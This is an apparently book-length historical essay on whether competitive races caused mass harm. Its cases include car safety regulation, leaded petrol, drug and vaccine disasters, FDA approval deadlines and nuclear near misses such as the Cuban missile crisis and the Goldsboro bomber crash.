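Ford tried to compete on safety in 1956. Robert McNamara, who ran the Ford division, advertised stronger door latches and a steering wheel designed to reduce injuries to the driver's chest, and buyers could pay extra for seat belts and a padded dashboard. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year. The industry took this as proof that safety does not sell, but the evidence was weak because Chevrolet had outsold Ford by a wider margin in 1955, before the campaign.

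In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that carmakers competed on looks and neglected what engineers knew about safety. Engineers already knew how to protect people in what they called the second collision, when the occupant hits the inside of the car. By Nader's figures, yearly styling changes added about 700 dollars to the price of a car, while the companies spent about 23 cents per car on safety. His most famous example was the Chevrolet Corvair, whose rear suspension he blamed for loss of control in sharp turns. A federal study later found that the Corvair handled no worse than similar cars of its time, but Nader's wider argument did not depend on that example.

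Nader's evidence shows that carmakers competed on the wrong things, not that they competed too hard. Three companies built about nine-tenths of American cars, and each could ignore seat belts without commercial risk as long as the other two did. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main carmakers, alleging that they had agreed not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting this. If the allegation was true, more competition would have produced cleaner cars sooner.

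Road deaths rose by 40 per cent in the five years before 1966, and deaths per mile driven rose too. In 1966 General Motors had to apologise to a Senate committee for having private detectives investigate the safety campaigner Ralph Nader. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act the same year, which let the federal government set standards for all new cars. By 1968 those standards required seat belts, so a carmaker that fitted them no longer bore a cost that its rivals avoided.

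### How many lives the standards saved

*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), written for NHTSA, estimates that safety equipment saved over 860,000 lives between 1968 and 2019. It credits 552,174, or 64 per cent, to the federal standards and the rest to equipment that carmakers adopted voluntarily. In 2019 the equipment saved about 40,100 people, more than the 36,355 who died in crashes.

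The benefits came slowly, because new standards didn't change cars already on the road and belts protected only the people who wore them. From 1968 to 1977, on the same estimates, the standards saved about 6,800 lives and voluntary equipment about 15,700, while 512,000 people died on the roads. Fewer than 15 per cent of occupants wore belts in 1983. New York became the first state to require belt use in 1984, as ABC17 News notes, and by 2007 more than 80 per cent of occupants wore them. Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* reports an earlier estimate that belts accounted for more than half of the lives saved by safety technology up to 2012.

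The 552,000 lives saved are the best available measure of what coordination achieved, but they don't show how many people died because of competition, since a monopolist might have left out the same equipment. Carmakers also became more willing to add safety equipment before they had to. By 2007 they were fitting electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, to a fifth of new cars and half of new light trucks, though it became compulsory only for 2012 models. Some carmakers may have been preparing for a rule they saw coming, but by then safety was also a selling point.

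The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the standards had saved no lives on balance. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without the required equipment. Peltzman used the pattern of deaths before the act to predict how many people would have died without it, and found that the actual number was about the same. He attributed this to drivers taking more risks because they were better protected. The data suggested that the standards had saved some occupants but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

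The newer estimates suggest a simpler reason for Peltzman's result. Simons and colleagues estimate that all safety equipment saved 2,225 lives in 1972, the last year Peltzman studied, equal to about 4 per cent of that year's deaths. A forecast of road deaths can easily be wrong by that much, so Peltzman's method could have missed the benefit even if no driver had changed speed.

Later researchers had better data. Robert Crandall and John Graham found in 1984 that the standards had saved many lives on balance, though there was some sign that riskier driving offset part of the benefit. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) compared states that made belts compulsory at different times. They found that belt use reduced total deaths, with no significant evidence that it made people drive more carelessly. But the reduction was clearly smaller than NHTSA's figures implied, so the 552,000 may be too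 high as well. Jensen reported for FairWarning that the agency concedes no database could support an exact count.

### Leaded petrol

The car industry may have done as much harm through its fuel as through crashes. An engine gets more power from a gallon if it compresses the mixture of fuel and air harder before burning it. With the petrol of the time, high compression made some of the mixture ignite too early. Sutton explains in *Thomas Midgley and the toxic legacy of leaded fuel* that this fault, called knocking, wastes power and damages the engine. On 9 December 1921, Midgley's team at GM found that they could prevent knocking by adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon, at a cost of about a penny.

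GM wanted better engines because it was losing to Ford, which built nearly half of all American cars. GM planned to overtake Ford's cheap, basic Model T by selling comfort, power and style (Rosner and Markowitz, *A 'Gift of God'?*, 1985). It succeeded by the end of the decade.

Everyone involved knew lead was poisonous. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect along busy streets. An official there opposed an investigation because it might take a year, and suggested relying on the industry's data. When the Surgeon General asked the chemical company DuPont about the danger, Midgley replied that nobody had done any experiments, but the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

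DuPont, which owned part of GM, made the additive. In a letter, its president, Irénée du Pont, ordered his staff to treat the work like a war order because "every day saved means one day advantage over possible competition". *How a Classic Occupational Disease Became an International Public Health Disaster* (Kovarik, 2005) quotes the letter and describes how workers opened the reaction vessels between batches and pressed half-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots, breathing the vapour. In September 1924 DuPont's engineers visited Standard Oil's new plant at Bayway, New Jersey, and judged its precautions "grossly inadequate". A month later five of the 49 men at Bayway died within days, and 35 others had tremors, hallucinations or other severe symptoms.

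A speaker at a conference the next year put the death toll across all three companies' sites at 11, while Kovarik's figures add up to 19. Haste to beat competitors explains these deaths better than it explains most steamboat deaths, because the companies knew about the hazard and could have proceeded more safely by building a closed plant first.

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel. The federal Bureau of Mines then announced that the fuel posed little danger to the public. GM had paid for the bureau's study. Ethyl, the company GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, had the right to approve the results before publication.

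On 20 May 1925 the Surgeon General brought industry and health experts together in Washington. Frank Howard, speaking for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God". The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly every car would be using the fuel before the public noticed. Ethyl suspended sales at the end of the meeting, and the Surgeon General appointed a panel of medical experts.

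The panel had only seven months. It studied 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found "no good grounds" for a ban, so sales resumed in 1926. Its members warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and urged the government to continue the research, but the government did not. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, produced most of the research for the next forty years.

By the 1930s about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson reported that the air of the northern hemisphere held about 1,000 times its natural amount of lead. The US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits in 1972, when few scientists would support them in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. Carmakers soon needed unleaded fuel anyway, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean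 exhaust gases. GM had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, so it no longer had money at stake.

Leaded petrol had almost disappeared from the United States by 1986 and from Europe by 2000. Type Investigations (2000) found that the remaining makers of the lead additive planned to keep selling it in poorer countries for as long as they could. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021.

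The review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* attributes millions of premature deaths to leaded gasoline, along with lower intelligence in children and heart disease and strokes in adults. When Algeria stopped using it, the United Nations Environment Programme said that the worldwide phase-out was preventing more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, about as many as road crashes cause. That number comes from a model, because doctors can't tell which heart attacks were due to lead, and it could be wrong by a large factor. But even a tenth of it would amount to mass harm every month. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that childhood exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by an average of 2.6 points.

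### Rivalry, profit or ignorance?

Ignorance is only a partial excuse, and it explains why the government let the companies continue better than it explains why GM chose lead. Nobody in 1925 could measure what small doses of lead do to a child's brain over ten years, and the panel's verdict was a fair reading of a bad study. One test result suggested that 70 per cent of the lead stayed in the engine, which made the exposure look much smaller than it was. But the companies had put the fuel on sale without doing any safety experiments, and then paid for and controlled much of the research that followed.

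Kovarik thinks GM chose tetraethyl lead for the money. Midgley calculated in 1923 that leaded petrol could win a fifth of the market and earn 3 cents a gallon, or 36 million dollars a year. GM could patent the use of tetraethyl lead as a fuel additive, but not the use of ordinary alcohol. Alcohol also prevented knocking when it made up 10 to 20 per cent of the fuel. GM's researchers had studied it since 1916, and Midgley had described it as an anti-knock agent in a 1922 paper. Yet he told chemists in April 1925 that lead was the only material available.

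The alternatives to lead had drawbacks that Kovarik treats lightly. Replacing even a tenth of the nation's petrol with alcohol would have required an enormous new industry, whereas a few chemical plants could make enough lead additive for everyone. Benzene, another substitute already on sale, causes leukaemia. Lead might have become the standard choice on cost alone, at least for some years. But several substitutes were in use and better refining methods were on the way, so a lack of alternatives cannot explain why leaded petrol lasted sixty years.

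Rivalry with Ford gave GM a reason to look for a better fuel, and fear of competing additives made the companies hurry. But competition probably did little to prolong people's exposure to lead. Other firms were selling the substitutes, and Ford told a member of the expert panel that alcohol was cheap and promising. Ethyl's owners controlled the additive as partners, so leaded fuel spread in the United States under something closer to a monopoly than a race. The owners also bore almost none of the harm, which fell on strangers decades later, so they would have had little reason to hold back even without rivals.

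## Do races to market make medicines more dangerous?

Until 1938, an American drug company could legally sell a new medicine without testing its safety, as General Motors and its partners had done with leaded petrol.

### Elixir Sulfanilamide

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers in the southern states wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. The company's chief chemist found that the drug would dissolve in diethylene glycol, a chemical used as antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but nobody checked whether it was poisonous. The first shipments went out in early September.

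The solvent destroyed victims' kidneys. The victims, many of them children with sore throats, were ill for one to three weeks. *Elixirs, diluents* puts the toll at 105 deaths, and USP, which sets quality standards for medicines, puts it at 107. Massengill had made 240 gallons of the elixir, and inspectors recovered all but about six. They could seize it only because the label was false: the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, and it contained none. If the company had called it a "solution", the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could not legally have seized it.

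A few simple animal tests or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger. Massengill was hurrying to meet demand, but there is no sign that it was trying to beat a rival's liquid version to market. Fear for its reputation didn't protect anybody, because the company didn't know it was taking a risk.

A bill to reform the drug law had been before Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which required a company to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

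### The Cutter polio vaccine

*Vaccines Through Centuries* describes how Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin competed for years to develop a polio vaccine. Salk's vaccine contained virus that manufacturers killed with formaldehyde. On 12 April 1955 researchers announced that a large field trial had succeeded, and the government licensed the vaccine the same day. Two weeks later, children who had received vaccine from Cutter Laboratories in California began to fall ill with polio.

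The table gives the cases among vaccinated people up to 21 May, from the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955).

| Manufacturer | People vaccinated | Polio cases | Paralytic cases | Cases per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter | 409,000 | 69 | 59 | 17 |
| Lilly | 2,514,000 | 29 | 10 | 1 |
| Wyeth | 776,000 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| Parke Davis | 1,234,000 | 2 | 2 | under 1 |
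| Pitman-Moore | 461,000 | 2 | 0 | under 1 |

Some of these children would have caught polio anyway, but most of those given Cutter's vaccine would not have. School clinics that used the vaccine had 35 cases, compared with about five expected based on earlier years. Paralysis also usually began in the injected limb. The final toll, including people who caught the virus from vaccinated children, was 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

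Cutter's process had left live virus in the vaccine. In *The Cutter Incident*, a review of Paul Offit's book on the case, Treanor (2006) lists several causes, including an especially virulent strain, insensitive tests and a switch to glass filters that had seemed trivial. Cutter had followed the official guidelines and released only batches that passed the recommended tests.

The government had been hasty too. It released most batches after reading the manufacturers' records, and had finished its own tissue-culture tests on only about half of them. The records left out batches the manufacturers had thrown away, so officials could not see how often live virus survived a process meant to kill it. The Public Health Service admitted that the vaccine had gone from experiment to mass production with "unprecedented rapidity".

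Rivalry between manufacturers is a weak explanation, since four other companies sold vaccine under the same pressure with little or no sign of harm. There was also good reason to hurry, because polio paralysed thousands of Americans in a bad summer. By 10 June the service had tightened its tests and started releasing vaccine again, so better tests probably required a delay of only weeks. But officials learned which tests to improve by investigating the failure.

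The government made its advisory standards binding and began to watch the factories more closely. A jury found that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to compensate the victims. Treanor is convinced by Offit's argument that this precedent almost destroyed the American vaccine industry before a federal scheme took over most claims. Liability can therefore be too strong as well as too weak. A vaccine maker that pays for every injury, but earns only a small part of what the vaccine is worth to the public, may stop making it.

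### Thalidomide

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in October 1957. An overdose of the older sedatives could kill, but laboratory animals survived enormous doses of thalidomide, so Grünenthal advertised it as completely safe. The company competed on safety, but its customers could not check the claim.

Thalidomide can stop a baby's limbs and organs from forming if the mother takes it during a window of about two weeks early in pregnancy. More than 10,000 babies were born with severe abnormalities, as Eguiluz and colleagues note, so the drug passed the threshold for mass harm within about five years. Grünenthal had not tested it on pregnant animals. Such a test might have missed the danger, because thalidomide causes limb defects in rabbits but few in rats.

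Grünenthal had less excuse for what it did later. Doctors began reporting nerve damage in adult patients in 1959, but the company played down the reports and kept selling the drug. It withdrew the drug in November 1961, after the paediatrician Widukind Lenz linked it to the birth defects. Grünenthal was defending a best-seller on which it held the patent, and a company can have that motive without being in a race.

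In the United States, the drug company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Under the 1938 act, it could start selling after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer who had just joined the agency, judged the evidence of safety inadequate and sent the application back. Each time the company resubmitted it, the 60 days began again. Kelsey then read about the nerve damage in a British medical journal and asked for proof that the drug would not harm a fetus. The company contacted her and her superiors about fifty times, but she did not approve the drug, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962.

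Ballentine credits the 1938 act with sparing the country a disaster like those in Germany and England. That is fair, although the act would have let the drug onto the market if a less stubborn reviewer had taken no action for two months. It also let Richardson-Merrell give doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for loosely supervised trials, and at least 17 American babies were born with defects. West Germany, with less than a third of America's population, had several thousand. If American women had taken the drug as widely as West German women did, the United States could well have had more than 10,000 victims.

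Congress responded with the Drug Amendments of 1962. The FDA now had to approve each new drug explicitly, and companies had to show in well-controlled trials that it worked. Requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, because it worked as a sedative.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

A 1992 law allows a better test of how much haste usually matters than three disasters can. It let the FDA charge drug companies fees, and in return the agency agreed to decide most applications by a deadline, later set at ten months for ordinary drugs and six for priority ones. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

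*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs the agency approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. In the paper's first version, 14 per cent of the near-deadline drugs later had a serious safety problem, compared with 3 per cent of the others. A serious problem meant that the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box", the strongest warning on an American drug label.

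The FDA pointed out mistakes in the data. Carpenter conceded that the team had missed four or five black-box warnings but said that the agency's own records had missed "a whole bunch". KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 per cent of 226 others. These are only about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few warnings could change the result substantially.

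In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated the analysis with 337 drugs. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for near-deadline drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.92 times as high. The deadlines had clearly changed the agency's behaviour. Once they were in force, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth.

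Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that this data set also contained clear errors and left out obvious differences between the drugs. When they fixed the errors and accounted for the differences, the link was no longer statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency was in effect defending its own record. But the objection is plausible because the number of withdrawals was small.

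A team without that stake in the dispute found a smaller effect. Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed 222 drugs the agency approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of almost 12 years. Drugs approved near the deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems, a broader category that included official safety announcements. But drugs the agency reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others.

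If speed itself were the danger, the fastest reviews should have had the worst results. Drugs approved near the deadline might have done worse because strong applications go through quickly, while doubtful ones stay under review until the deadline forces a decision. That could happen even if every review was thorough. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing near-deadline drugs with drugs approved after similar lengths of review before the deadlines existed, and still found a difference.

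It is also unclear what reviewers could have done with more time. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, concluded that reviewers could not have foreseen most later problems from the data they had. But that analysis covered only easily quantified information, and a careful reader of a long application might notice other things.

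Regulators also hurry without any formal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals surge in December in the United States, Europe and Asia, apparently because officials want to clear their desks. December drugs attracted about 20 per cent more reports of adverse effects. Cohen and colleagues turned this into a rough estimate of deaths in the United States and the European Union:

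$$77 \text{ drugs} \times 1{,}200 \text{ reports} \times 0.20 \times 0.076 \approx 1{,}400 \text{ deaths a year},$$

where 0.076 is the share of American reports that involve a death. Other assumptions gave up to 9,000. These numbers deserve little weight, because a report that a patient died after taking a drug doesn't show that the drug was the cause, and the American result was only weakly significant.

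These studies compare hurried officials with less hurried ones. None compares companies that had a competitor close behind with companies that had none, so they don't measure the effect of rivalry. Drug companies did pay for the deadlines, but they have reason to want faster decisions even without a rival, because each month of waiting costs them sales. The evidence supports a modest link between rushed decisions and unsafe drugs, but it provides very little information about how much of the rush comes from racing.

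### The COVID-19 vaccines

The race for a COVID-19 vaccine in 2020 was much faster than the race for a polio vaccine, and the companies had a lot at stake. In September, nine of them publicly promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. In October, the FDA told them that it wanted at least two months of follow-up for half of the participants, so a company would have gained nothing in the American market by stopping its trial early.

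Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech enrolled about 43,000 people in their Covid-19 vaccine trial, and Moderna enrolled about 30,000 in its own. Both vaccines prevented around 95 per cent of symptomatic cases. The FDA authorised Pfizer's on 11 December 2020, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the genome of the virus. Companies and governments saved much of the time by taking financial risks rather than medical ones. Companies overlapped the stages of testing, and governments paid for factories to make vaccines that might not have worked.

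Even trials of this size can miss very rare harms. If an injury affects a fraction $p$ of recipients, the chance of seeing no cases among $N$ vaccinated people is about $e^{-pN}$. This falls to about 5 per cent when $pN = 3$, so a trial that vaccinates 21,000 people has roughly a 5 per cent chance of missing a harm that affects 1 in 7,000, and a higher chance of missing a rarer one.

Two such harms appeared after the vaccines were in general use. Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, affected roughly 1 in 9,400 American boys aged 16 and 17 after their second Pfizer dose, and most recovered quickly. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine caused a dangerous clotting disorder in about 4 people per million. American officials paused its use in April 2021 after six cases among nearly 7 million doses, and by the end of that year they had confirmed nine deaths. A slower trial of the same size would probably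 have missed the clots too, so the clots are hard to blame on the race.

Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Global Impact of the First Year of COVID-19 Vaccination*, estimated that the vaccines prevented 14.4 million deaths in a year, or 19.8 million when unreported COVID-19 deaths are included. Ioannidis and colleagues (2025) assumed a less deadly virus and weaker protection, and estimated that the vaccines had prevented 2.5 million deaths by late 2024. Even the lowest estimate far exceeds the number of deaths that health agencies have attributed to the vaccines.

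The common limits did not bind everyone. Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine in August 2020, before its large trial began. The vaccine later appeared to work and no disaster followed, but the Russian government could not have known that when it took the risk.

### What slow approval costs

People who die waiting for a drug are much harder to identify than people killed by a bad drug. Sam Peltzman, the economist who later questioned the car safety standards, tried to measure the harm done by waiting in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies introduced about 41 new drugs a year in the decade before the 1962 amendments, but only about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman's model, based on the size of the drug market, predicted no such fall. He concluded that patients had wasted little money on ineffective drugs before the law, and that the loss of new drugs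 hurt them as much as a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on prescriptions.

The law probably did not cause the whole decline, which had begun before 1962 and also occurred abroad. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had introduced much milder rules. Over the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in America and threefold in Britain. If the American number would otherwise have fallen only as much as the British one, the stricter American rules still halved the number of new drugs per dollar.

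Britain also received many new drugs years before the United States. One was practolol, a heart drug that went on sale there in 1970. Within a few years doctors discovered that it could damage the eyes, and some patients went blind. The manufacturer withdrew it from general use. American patients avoided the harm because the FDA had never approved the drug.

Faster approval is most valuable to patients who have no good alternative. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* notes that drugs on the FDA's faster pathways have more safety problems after approval. But many of those drugs treat cancer and other serious diseases, and FDA officials quoted by RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, consider a greater risk "medically acceptable" for such diseases.

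The most direct comparison of the two kinds of harm concerns the 1992 deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs had been worth between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons at no more than 56,000 years, even on the extreme assumption that the faster reviews caused all of it. The gain is less certain than the loss, because they inferred it from what people paid for the drugs instead of counting survivors. The loss estimate leaves out harm from dangerous drugs that stayed on the market with a stronger warning. However, that harm would have to be larger than the harm they counted for the faster reviews to have taken more years of life than they saved.

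## How close has the nuclear arms race come to catastrophe?

Governments that built nuclear weapons answered to no regulator, and because they worked in secret, each had to guess what its rivals were doing. The United States guessed wrong at least twice. Haydn Belfield argues in *Are you really in a race?* (2022) that the Manhattan Project and the American rush to build long-range missiles in the late 1950s both rested on mistaken beliefs about the enemy.

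### Racing against rivals who weren't racing

German scientists first split the uranium atom, so Leo Szilard and other refugee physicists had good reason to fear a German bomb when they appealed to President Roosevelt in 1939. Roosevelt approved the American programme in October 1941. Eight months later, Germany's leaders decided against a large programme of their own. Their advisers thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the arms factories needed the workers and materials. Werner Heisenberg, the leading scientist on the German project, also could not guarantee that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. By the end of 1944, American intelligence officers had captured enough German papers to see that no German bomb was coming. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, but almost all the other scientists stayed.

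Belfield thinks the mistake may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade, since the project cost 0.4 per cent of national income in its peak year and would have been hard to justify in peacetime. A bomb that arrived in the mid-1950s would have come after Stalin's death, when rivals might have agreed on limits more easily. The figure of a decade is a guess, and somebody might well have built a bomb by 1950, because British scientists had concluded in 1941 that one was feasible and a small Soviet programme began during the war.

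The belief in a missile gap was a plainer error. In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, a panel advising President Eisenhower warned that the Soviets were pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Air Force and the CIA expected them to have several hundred by 1961, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". In 1961, a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet total at four, when the United States had about forty.

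The build-up continued after the estimate was corrected. The United States deployed 1,000 missiles of a newer type. The Soviet Union built up its own force in the 1960s, and by the early 1970s it had more ICBMs than the United States.

The Soviet Union made the same kind of mistake about biological weapons. It assumed that the United States would cheat on the 1972 treaty banning them, although President Nixon had already ended the American programme. Partly because of this assumption, the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

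### Deaths from bombs, accidents and fallout

The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between about 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year. Either bomb alone passed the threshold for mass harm. Without the fear of a German bomb, the war would probably have ended before anybody had a nuclear weapon, so in that sense a race caused the deaths. The net effect is much harder to judge, because a longer war would also have killed people. Firebombing killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in a single night in March 1945.

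Weapons factories did further damage. The Soviet Union hurried to build the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals to match the American bomb, and from 1949 the plant released radioactive waste into the Techa River, where nearly 30,000 people lived along the banks. In September 1957 one of the plant's waste tanks exploded after its cooling failed. About 10,000 people had to leave their homes, and nobody has a reliable count of the deaths.

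Less than two weeks later, a reactor caught fire at Windscale in England. Britain wanted a hydrogen bomb before an international test ban could stop it. To make the ingredients faster, managers had trimmed the cooling fins on the reactor's fuel, which narrowed the margin of safety. Badly placed instruments also misled the operators. Estimates of the number of cancers the fire caused run as high as about 240.

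Fallout from weapons tests probably killed far more people, but the estimates differ enormously. An explosion in the open air lifts radioactive particles high into the atmosphere, and they come down over months or years, often in rain. Cows eat contaminated grass, and children drink the milk. Each person's dose is tiny, so researchers usually assume that harm is proportional to dose:

$$\text{deaths} = \text{people} \times \text{average dose} \times \text{risk per unit of dose}.$$

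If 3 billion people each receive one millisievert, less than half of a year's natural background dose, and the risk of fatal cancer is 5 per cent per sievert, 150,000 of them will die. If very small doses do no harm, the true number is far lower. No study of cancer patients could determine which is right, because an effect of that size would be undetectable among cancers from other causes.

American government scientists used this approach and estimated about 11,000 extra cancer deaths in the United States. In 2017, the economist Keith Meyers instead compared death rates in counties that received more and less fallout, and estimated that it had killed between 340,000 and 690,000 Americans by 1973. His estimate is at least thirty times higher, though other differences between the counties may account for some of the gap. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War estimated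 in 1991 that fallout would cause 430,000 cancer deaths worldwide by 2000 and 2.4 million eventually. The lowest of these figures is slightly above the threshold for mass harm.

The race caused most of this harm, since governments tested mainly to keep up with or overtake each other. More than half of the explosive power of all open-air tests came in 1961 and 1962.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba, partly to deter an American invasion and partly to make up for its shortage of ICBMs. President Kennedy learned of them on 16 October. Martin Hellman recounts in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. Kennedy persuaded newspapers to hold the story for several days, during which he chose a naval blockade instead. None of the Americans knew that Soviet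 troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. Robert McNamara, then Secretary of Defense, later said that the troops would almost certainly have used them against an invasion force.

The most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis was 27 October 1962. A Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed four days earlier to attack any site that shot down a U-2, but Kennedy held back. Another U-2, on a flight to the North Pole, strayed deep into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters chased it, and American fighters took off to protect it. Because of the alert, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, which a lone pilot could physically fire without anybody's permission. The U-2 ran out of fuel and glided out of Soviet airspace before the opposing fighters met.

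On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) reports that Washington had told Moscow about the practice charges, but nobody told the submarine's crew. B-59's radio antennas were damaged, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might have begun. By one crew member's account, he ordered his men to ready a nuclear torpedo. A launch from B-59 required the agreement of three senior officers, and one of them, Vasili Arkhipov, talked Savitsky into surfacing. On the other three submarines in the group, a launch required only the captain and the political officer to agree.

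That account became public forty years later. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) note in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that in some other accounts, Arkhipov calmed the captain but the submarine never came close to firing.

On 28 October 1962 Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in a hundred, and another adviser, Douglas Dillon, thought there had been no real risk.

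### A false alarm and a falling bomb

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the warning centre, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, although he had no hard evidence and was breaking standard procedure. He later explained that the system was only months old and that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. Investigators found that sunlight had triggered the satellite's sensors.

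Petrov did not control any missiles. If he had passed the warning on, his superiors could still have doubted it, and ground radars would have detected no missiles a few minutes later. But relations with the United States were very bad that autumn, and Soviet leaders would have had little time to wait for the radars.

In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two hydrogen bombs, each about 250 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The break-up pulled out the safety pins. One bomb's parachute opened, its timer and batteries started as they would have over a target, and it sent a firing signal when it hit the ground. A single low-voltage switch, which the crew had to set from inside the aircraft, was still in the safe position and blocked the signal. The other bomb fell without a working parachute, so its main battery never started. The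 impact turned its switch to "armed" but also wrecked the contacts.

Parker Jones, a government weapons engineer, reviewed the Goldsboro accident in 1969 and judged that a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have bypassed the switch. The bomber was in the air because the Air Force kept some armed aircraft flying so that a surprise missile attack could not destroy them on the ground. The Soviet missiles it feared hardly existed, so the accident is one of the few near misses that can be traced directly to a race based on a mistaken belief. The Air Force ended the flights after two more bombers crashed and scattered plutonium, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968.

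### Attempts at a probability

Baum and colleagues collected 60 incidents that might have led to nuclear war and sorted the possible routes to war into 14 scenarios. They declined to calculate a probability, because that requires knowing how close each incident came to war, and historians disagree. Historians cannot tell from the files whether an incident had a 1 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of ending in war, yet the difference greatly changes the total risk. Over 60 incidents, a 1 per cent chance each gives a 45 per cent chance of at least one war, while a 0.1 per cent chance each gives 6 per cent.

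Hellman, an engineer, thinks a rough figure is still useful and puts the risk of nuclear war at about 1 per cent a year, with a range from a third of a per cent to 3 per cent. Hellman reaches this figure by ruling out the extremes. A risk of 10 per cent a year is too high, because the world has had large arsenals since 1955 without a nuclear war. A risk of 0.1 per cent is too low, because it would mean that current policies could probably last a thousand years. At the past rate, there would be fifteen crises as bad as the Cuban missile crisis in that time, and Hellman expects at least one of them to end in war. One per cent is halfway between the two extremes on a scale of powers of ten.

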